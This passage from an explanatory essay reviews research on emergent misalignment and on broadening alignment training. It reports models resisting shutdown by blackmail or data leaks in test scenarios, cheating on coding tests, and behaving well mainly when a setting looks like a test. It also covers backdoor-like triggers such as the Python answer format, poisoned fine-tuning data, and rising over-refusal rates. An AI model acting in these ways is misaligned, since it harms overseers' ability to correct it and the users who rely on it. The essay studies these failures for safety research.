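Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared learning to be misaligned in general with learning to be misaligned only on the narrow fine-tuning task. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that the general solution takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Penalising a model for drifting from the original model's answers can suppress the broad misalignment, but the misalignment returns after a little training without the penalty.

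This resembles the experiments on modular arithmetic, where training with weight decay eventually favoured whichever circuit needed smaller weights. It also resembles the toy rule with an exception for green objects. The narrow rule is the broad rule plus a condition on when to apply it, so it takes more to describe. Researchers at OpenAI proposed that pretraining teaches a model many personas and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies an immoral one. If so, the network already contains most of the broad rule's description.

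Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to lead a model to the narrow rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 schedules on one model and one dataset of risky financial advice. Runs that fit the training data better generally behaved worse outside it. There seemed to be exceptions with only 24 test questions, where a run with lower training loss than another could still score up to 17 points higher out of 100 on good behaviour. With 200 or more questions, the largest such gap was about 4 points.

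The same study suggests that models generalise the bad behaviour because the fine-tuning examples aren't diverse and distinct enough to show its limits. But even models fine-tuned on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum showed some broad misalignment, though less than those fine-tuned on the most downvoted answers. Part of the effect may therefore come from the loss of earlier safety training rather than a preference for a broad malicious rule.

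### Where the misbehaviour spreads

The effects of fine-tuning can be broad but uneven. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best, so the answer to any single prompt is less predictable than −0.73 suggests.

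Rewriting some of the training data in another format without changing its content cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. For example, bad medical advice was turned into a small program that returns the advice.

These results count against the idea that every such model has adopted the same evil persona. When Li, Dai and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance from the data. They also compared the directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to misalignment. These directions were similar for medical and financial advice but almost unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%. So the learned rule seems to be broader than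 the training task but still tied to the kind of data the model was trained on.

Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers as well as models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect turned out to depend on response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

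### Adding examples of good behaviour

The obvious fix is to add examples of good behaviour outside coding, which contradict the rule "behave badly everywhere". Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the standard test questions with and without an instruction to put the answer in a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
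|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Adding good conversations to the insecure code contradicts only the broadest rule, which is to behave badly everywhere. All the training data still fits the rule "behave badly when the prompt looks like code", which is much broader than writing insecure code. Yet even a mix with one good conversation for every nine pieces of insecure code looks successful on the plain questions. This repeats the switch from colour to size, but the consequence is worse because the standard test no longer detects the problem.

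A second dataset consisted entirely of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poisonous ingredients. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had taught the model to link its misbehaviour to fish, but not to confine it to recipes.

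Training on good conversations *after* the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 of them, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in the Python format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate on plain questions. Dubiński and colleagues also tested models trained on the insecure code written for teachers. When the question included a similar note about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

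The choice of good examples matters too. Kaczér and colleagues picked them with a score:

score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means that an aligned model would readily give this answer and a misaligned one wouldn't. The score therefore gives an automatic way to find distinguishing examples, without anyone having to describe the unwanted rule. The misaligned models used for scoring were trained on other datasets, so a company could score examples before seeing a customer's data.

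The top-scoring examples were mostly refusals, which made the fine-tuned models' answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered the refusals out. Using the remaining examples gave the best overall results of the defences they compared. Randomly chosen good examples had a mediocre effect and made answers less coherent. The test for broad misalignment used general questions, so it could have missed misalignment that appears only with a hidden trigger, such as the Python format.

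### Changing what the model reads first

All these fixes change the training examples, but one can instead change the learner so that the intended rule becomes the simplest one that fits the existing examples.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model spec is a document in which a developer explains how a model should behave and why. The researchers generated varied texts discussing such a spec, trained the model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

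The simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. These could reflect a general preference for affordable things, a general preference for American things, or no wider value. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, was trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to patriotism. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first favoured cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the cheese preferences.

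The documents may supply part of a rule's description in advance, as ordinary pretraining can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of favourite cheeses takes 40 bits to describe, and that a rule about affordability and a rule about patriotism take 60 bits each. Fine-tuning on cheese would favour the list because it is the shortest. If the model has already learned that its taste in cheese comes from a concern for affordability, pointing to that concern might take only 10 bits. The affordability rule would then be the shortest, even though no example has contradicted the other two. This is an interpretation, since nobody measured description lengths in this experiment, but it fits the earlier finding that more pretraining led RoBERTa to prefer grammatical features over surface ones.

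Documents are appealing because they let designers describe situations they can't yet demonstrate. For example, a document can mention glass cubes that no one will be able to photograph until next year.

### Tests on agents

The more serious test gave a model control of a company's email. The model discovered that the company might replace it, and had a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning conversations included no such scenario and were all single exchanges, without tools or long documents to read. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment.

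| Model | Harmful actions before either stage | After fine-tuning with written reasoning | After midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed. On Qwen2.5-32B, midtraining followed by fine-tuning matched fine-tuning alone with about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data. But enough demonstrations can sometimes replace the midtraining documents. When fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without midtraining.

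Li, Wichers and colleagues then compared three versions of the spec, all with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added more detailed sub-rules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions improved behaviour. With rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases, compared with 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining the values behind a rule apparently makes the rule harder to reinterpret in this way.

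### The stress test

Four months later, *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which sets rules of fairness and never mentions cost, or pick the cheapest crew. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights. The researchers trained one version on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about clerks who follow the charter, and another on the same amount of text about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

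When the motives later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. So midtraining determined which motive the model learned from an ambiguous dataset, in a much larger model than the one in the cheese experiment.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over profit, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

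Baines and colleagues treat this as brittleness, which it is if the 164 examples are mistakes, but examples that distinguish between two rules should also have this effect. After the replacement, the profit rule fits all 8,192 assignments and the charter rule fits 98% of them. By Quinlan and Rivest's formula, listing 164 exceptions among 8,192 examples takes about 1,170 bits, so the charter rule would stay ahead only if the documents made it at least that much shorter to encode than the profit rule. Midtraining can decide between rules that fit the data equally well, but a consistent set of counterexamples outweighs it. This helps designers who can supply correct counterexamples, but it also means that a few wrong ones in the data can do harm.

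The contaminated model seems to have combined two goals, like the maze agents drawn to both the cheese and the corner, rather than simply swapping one rule for the other. It followed the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive, whereas price had little effect on the model trained only on ambiguous examples.

Using midtraining to teach rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrates is harder, and the results are discouraging. The charter has seven clauses that can decide a choice, and for this test the researchers demonstrated five. After midtraining on documents about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time, up from 19%. A smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, improved less, reaching 37% from a starting point of 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. In a separate experiment with an invented programming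 language, models used the undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning went on.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In one model that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter raised compliance by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

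Baines and colleagues also repeated the original experiments. In the cheese experiment, they tested whether the documents and the fine-tuning together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, since reading pro-American text might make a model more pro-American regardless of cheese. Across six models and two values, they found a clear combined effect of this kind in six of twelve cases, a marginal one in one case, and uncertain results in the other five. Llama, the model from the original experiment, showed the combined effect for patriotism but not for affordability.

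The email result was more robust. The researchers' own Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 6% of tests after midtraining and fine-tuning. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples demonstrated the opposite of the spec, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without midtraining. When 20% did, the midtrained model returned to its original rate of harmful actions. Qwen3-32B deteriorated more slowly and reached its original rate only when 80% of the examples opposed the spec.

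The amount of bad data that midtraining can tolerate varies greatly between settings. Most conditions in the stress test had a single training run, and the researchers, who copied published methods, expect leading developers to have better ones. I would put more weight on the repeated finding that conflicting examples weaken the effect than on any particular percentage.

### Varied instructions and varied refusals

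Fine-tuning data can also vary in its instructions and responses. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues studied the variety of instructions, using controlled text-rewriting tasks. Their models followed unfamiliar instructions only when the training instructions came from a wide enough range of domains. More variety within a few domains was not enough.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied the answers instead. They took one set of harmful requests and built four datasets of refusals, from the least to the most varied:

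1. The same sentence every time: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
2. One of ten similar sentences, chosen at random.
3. Refusals that another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote for each request.
4. Those refusals rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical.

Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, became safer when trained on the more varied refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned the models again, either on harmful answers or on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Models trained on the narrower refusals lost their safety faster, even from the same starting level of safety. This pattern held on average over three runs with different seeds.

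Their explanation is that a behaviour concentrated on a few outputs is easier to undo. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull away from safe behaviour is proportional to

*S* × Σ *pᵢ*²

where *S* is the probability of a safe answer and *pᵢ* is the probability of each particular safe answer, given that the answer is safe. (A matching term for unsafe answers pulls the other way.) For one fixed sentence the sum is 1, and for ten equally likely sentences it is 0.1. The full theory also accounts for similarity between answers, so ten near-copies of one apology count for less variety than ten different replies.

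This mechanism doesn't involve contradicting a rival rule. All four datasets pair the same harmful requests with refusals, so "refuse everything" fits each of them equally well, and a safety score based only on harmful requests can't detect whether a model has learned that rule. The datasets also differ in more than variety, because a refusal written for a particular request can explain what is wrong with it, unlike a stock apology, and is probably longer. Response length caused trouble in *An Emergent Mirage*, so it would be worth repeating this experiment with matched lengths.

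A model's earlier training still matters even when refusals are varied. In further experiments, Huang and colleagues trained models on bad advice, retrained them on good advice until they behaved normally again, and then showed them the bad advice again. The longer the first exposure, the faster the misbehaviour returned.

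## Developers' reports on broadening safety training

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both published experiments on the data they use to train models to behave well. They worked with models close to their own products and improved behaviour in situations that the training data left out. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the variety of the data, because its quality and amount often changed as well.

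### Training on scenarios like the test

In a fictional test scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it was ordinary chats without tools, so the rule "behave well in a chat" fit the data as well as the rule "behave well". They think that when Claude acted as an agent, it fell back on expectations from its pretraining data, which includes many badly behaved AIs from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the name.

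The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the test. In each one, an AI has a strong goal and a chance to achieve it unethically, for instance by sabotaging a competing AI, but does not take that chance. This training only lowered the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

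They then kept the scenarios and changed the responses. To generate the new responses, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to be honest and to respect established rules, then removed these instructions before training. The new responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the difference didn't come from the amount of data.

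All these transcripts show the right action. But an AI that ignores a chance to blackmail someone may have rejected the idea or never considered it, and a transcript without reasons is consistent with both. Including written reasons probably rules out more rival rules, even though it doesn't widen the range of situations.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the AI for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The AI only has to answer, and its own survival isn't at stake.

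| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

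The advice data also produced the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and that model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the test. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

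The two datasets differed in how Anthropic produced the responses as well as in how closely they resembled the test, and better responses may explain much of the advice data's advantage. For the advice data, a model rewrote each response while consulting the relevant part of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the responses in the test-like scenarios. When the researchers skipped this step for the advice data, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no added training. When they instead skipped a similar rewrite of the users' questions, the rate was only 2%, a rise within the margin of error.

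*SIGMA* (2026) reports a similar transfer from conversations to agents. Training on single exchanges about dilemmas cut average misconduct in agent tests from 79.1% to 3.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 9.0% with reinforcement learning. A carefully curated safety dataset reduced it only to 27.2%. The method relies on a written model spec and worked best when the spec included explanations.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about short hypothetical situations are a poor guide to what an agent built on that model will do. An agent receives a stream of emails, files and messages in which nobody points out the important fact, and it can act in many ways instead of choosing from a few listed options. They see the same weakness in current alignment training. Claude 4's training in chats did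 not carry over well to agents, which fits their argument. But the advice data and *SIGMA* show that training on conversations can carry over, at least to simulated agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard the question as open.

### Unused tools and varied system prompts

Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly in a reinforcement learning experiment. They started with conversations that already covered many topics. In most, the user made a harmful request, and the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) was brief or absent. They left the users' messages unchanged but added tool definitions and more varied and complex system prompts. The tools were never useful for answering the request.

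When they mixed these conversations with the original ones, behaviour in the three misconduct tests improved faster during training. The gain was small but significant. This result fits the idea that the original data was also consistent with a rival rule, "behave well in a plain chat". A harmful request accompanied by tools contradicts that rule, even if the tools are useless.

Because the researchers changed both the tools and the system prompts, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Some of the new system prompts were also attempts to describe circumstances that would justify helping with the harmful request, so those conversations were harder as well as more varied.

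### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic also trained models on documents before fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues did in model spec midtraining. Training on many documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The most effective documents about the constitution either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way. Kutasov and colleagues think the variety of formats helped.

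Larger collections worked better, up to about 350 million tokens. But the smaller collections weren't random samples of the larger ones, so the content changed along with the amount. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less successful attempt with a similar amount of text. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the good action, and another copy on documents in which the AIs choose the bad one. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

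The copy trained on good examples did better on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but the two copies scored about the same on most tests with realistic chats. When tested as agents, neither differed significantly on average from a copy that wasn't trained on the documents. Training on a few hundred million tokens about good behaviour is therefore not enough by itself. The outcomes may have differed between the two companies because OpenAI's documents all described AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, while Anthropic's covered its constitution from many angles. The models and their later training also differed, so the two reports can't show whether the documents were the cause.

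### Good conduct learned from one domain

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied the opposite of emergent misalignment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wanted to know whether rewarding good conduct in some situations would improve it in others. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a warehouse manager wants to update the software of 620 robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

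These conversations made up 5% of the data for a reinforcement learning run. A baseline model used the same amount of computation but only standard data. The model with the added conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and benefit, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 evaluations showed a significant improvement and three a significant decline.

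The researchers then limited the added 5% to conversations about health. This model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of the improvements were significant. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the share on which the model avoided cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. On questions from the research on emergent misalignment, the gain was small and not significant, although the baseline already scored 84%. In a separate run, the researchers left out health and science, and scores on health evaluations still rose about as much as with all twelve domains.

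This is evidence that safety training doesn't have to cover every domain in which people will use a model. As in emergent misalignment, a broad rule may be simpler for the network than the same rule limited to one domain. Here the broad rule is the intended one, so training may not need examples from law or engineering to rule out "be honest only about health".

However, the health-only run doesn't show that variety is unnecessary. The health conversations covered only one domain, but they could still include many situations and kinds of good conduct, and the other 95% of the training data was as varied as before. The main results also don't show whether twelve domains worked better than one, because they compare each model with the baseline on a different set of evaluations.

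Format may also limit how far language models generalize their training more than topic does. Claude 4's good behaviour in chats didn't extend reliably to agentic tasks, and GPT-4o could learn to misbehave mainly when asked to answer in Python. But the OpenAI model trained on all twelve domains became less deceptive when using tools, although the added conversations did not specifically reward honest tool use.

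### The reward and the refusals

Varied situations alone did not produce OpenAI's result. Jagadeesh and colleagues repeated the run with the same conversations from all twelve domains, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. Scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the chosen traits significantly improved seven. A conversation that could distinguish good conduct from ordinary helpfulness teaches the wrong rule if training rewards helpfulness, as a mislabelled blue cube does.

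A model could also score well on many safety tests by refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. To check whether this explained the gains, the researchers compared only the cases where both models had answered. The model trained on the chosen traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so it had learned more than to refuse when in doubt. But refusals in everyday chats nearly doubled, which suggests that the added data didn't fully rule out excessive caution.

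The researchers also fine-tuned this model to give bad medical advice, a standard way to cause emergent misalignment. On a general test of misalignment, its score fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The chosen traits may not explain the difference, because any long reinforcement learning run might make a model harder to change.

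### Broad and narrow data of the same size

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, compared equal amounts of broad and narrow safety data. They started with a small open model that they had trained only to be helpful, and it gave harmful responses to more than 90% of the test requests. They then trained each new model on 500 helpfulness examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harmful request or came from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts.

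The researchers repeated this with four constitutions, based respectively on the consequences of actions, moral duties, virtues, and obedience to people. A larger model used one of these constitutions to criticise and revise each response before training.

With every constitution, the narrow models were much safer than the original model but less safe than the broad one. Even the worst narrow model gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original. The narrow models were also much safer than the original in certain other categories, such as misinformation, even though the researchers had removed examples that belonged to those categories from the narrow data.

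The constitution based on virtues produced the safest model when the training data was broad, but the one based on consequences did when the data covered only harassment. A developer who compares constitutions only after broad training may therefore choose one that works less well in unfamiliar situations.

This is clearer evidence for breadth than either company's report, but the broad models also had the advantage of training on examples from the tested categories. A model can do better on misinformation because it has practised refusing it, without learning a more general rule. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to leave the tested category out of the training data and vary the rest. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this for classifiers that flag unsafe conversations in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.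 They found that training on six other kinds of failure together clearly helped with some unseen kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference for most.

### The argument for training on high-stakes decisions

In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Seth Herd argues that developers should train models on situations well beyond those they expect the next release to encounter. Herd, who used to work on neural network models of the brain, compares the problem to recognising forks. A network that has seen forks with three to five prongs, from many angles and in varied light, may still fail on a two-pronged fork. Showing it forks from more angles wouldn't help, because the new fork differs in its number of prongs.

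Herd therefore distinguishes between adding new types of decision to safety training and varying the context, length and details of each decision. The new decisions would include the ones that worry safety researchers most. For example, a user might argue persuasively that the model should copy its weights to a place outside its developer's control. Or the model might infer that it could steer the people around it towards a world that most of them would prefer. Herd thinks that including a small proportion of such examples would take few resources and be safer than hoping that good behaviour on small tasks will extend to these decisions.

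Herd also thinks this could backfire. Developers might train a model to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, then add some examples in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant. A model that reasons well might notice that this conclusion fits only a small part of its training data and conflicts with the rest, and decide that it had been wrong about its goals.

One reader of the post objected that Anthropic seemed to have tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of when it was being tested. If every example of a high-stakes decision looks like a test, the rule "behave well when this looks like a test" fits all of them. Herd agreed that this was bad news and suggested that more varied contexts might help. *Teaching Claude Why* later confirmed that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like its misconduct tests. It also warns that such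 training can hide a problem without removing it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for test awareness by using real conversations, which should look less like tests. Sixteen of their 53 evaluations used data from real users, and the model trained on the chosen traits did better on 14 of them. The average gain on these 16 was only 3.6 percentage points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The evaluations measure different things, so the gap may be unrelated to test awareness, but it is a reason not to assume that the 9.1-point average gain across all 53 would carry over to ordinary use.

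Another reader said the hard part was finding situations to hold back for testing. Once developers train on a type of decision, they can no longer use it to check how the model handles unfamiliar ones. Larger sets of tests only partly solve this. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score on their tests doesn't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't examine. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their 53 evaluations may depend on some of the same underlying tendencies as the training data. They see this as part of their hypothesis, but it also means the evaluations can't be counted as independent checks.

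Another objection is that if a program could reliably produce good decisions for new situations, developers could use it directly, and if it couldn't, it would fill the training set with broad but shallow examples. Herd replied that training a model on the decisions is cheaper than running the program every time, and builds the judgment into the model's weights. The concern about quality is justified, since Anthropic's advice data had almost no effect when it was produced by the same method without the final rewriting of responses.

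One reader also asked which dimensions developers should broaden. Pictures of forks differ in prongs and lighting, but nobody has an agreed way to measure how different two conversations are. Herd agreed that nobody knows, and gave an example of what could go wrong. A model may represent both honesty in general and honesty only when someone can tell the difference, and rewarding honest answers could strengthen either one. Developers can reward honesty only where they can recognise it, so varying the topic wouldn't separate the two.
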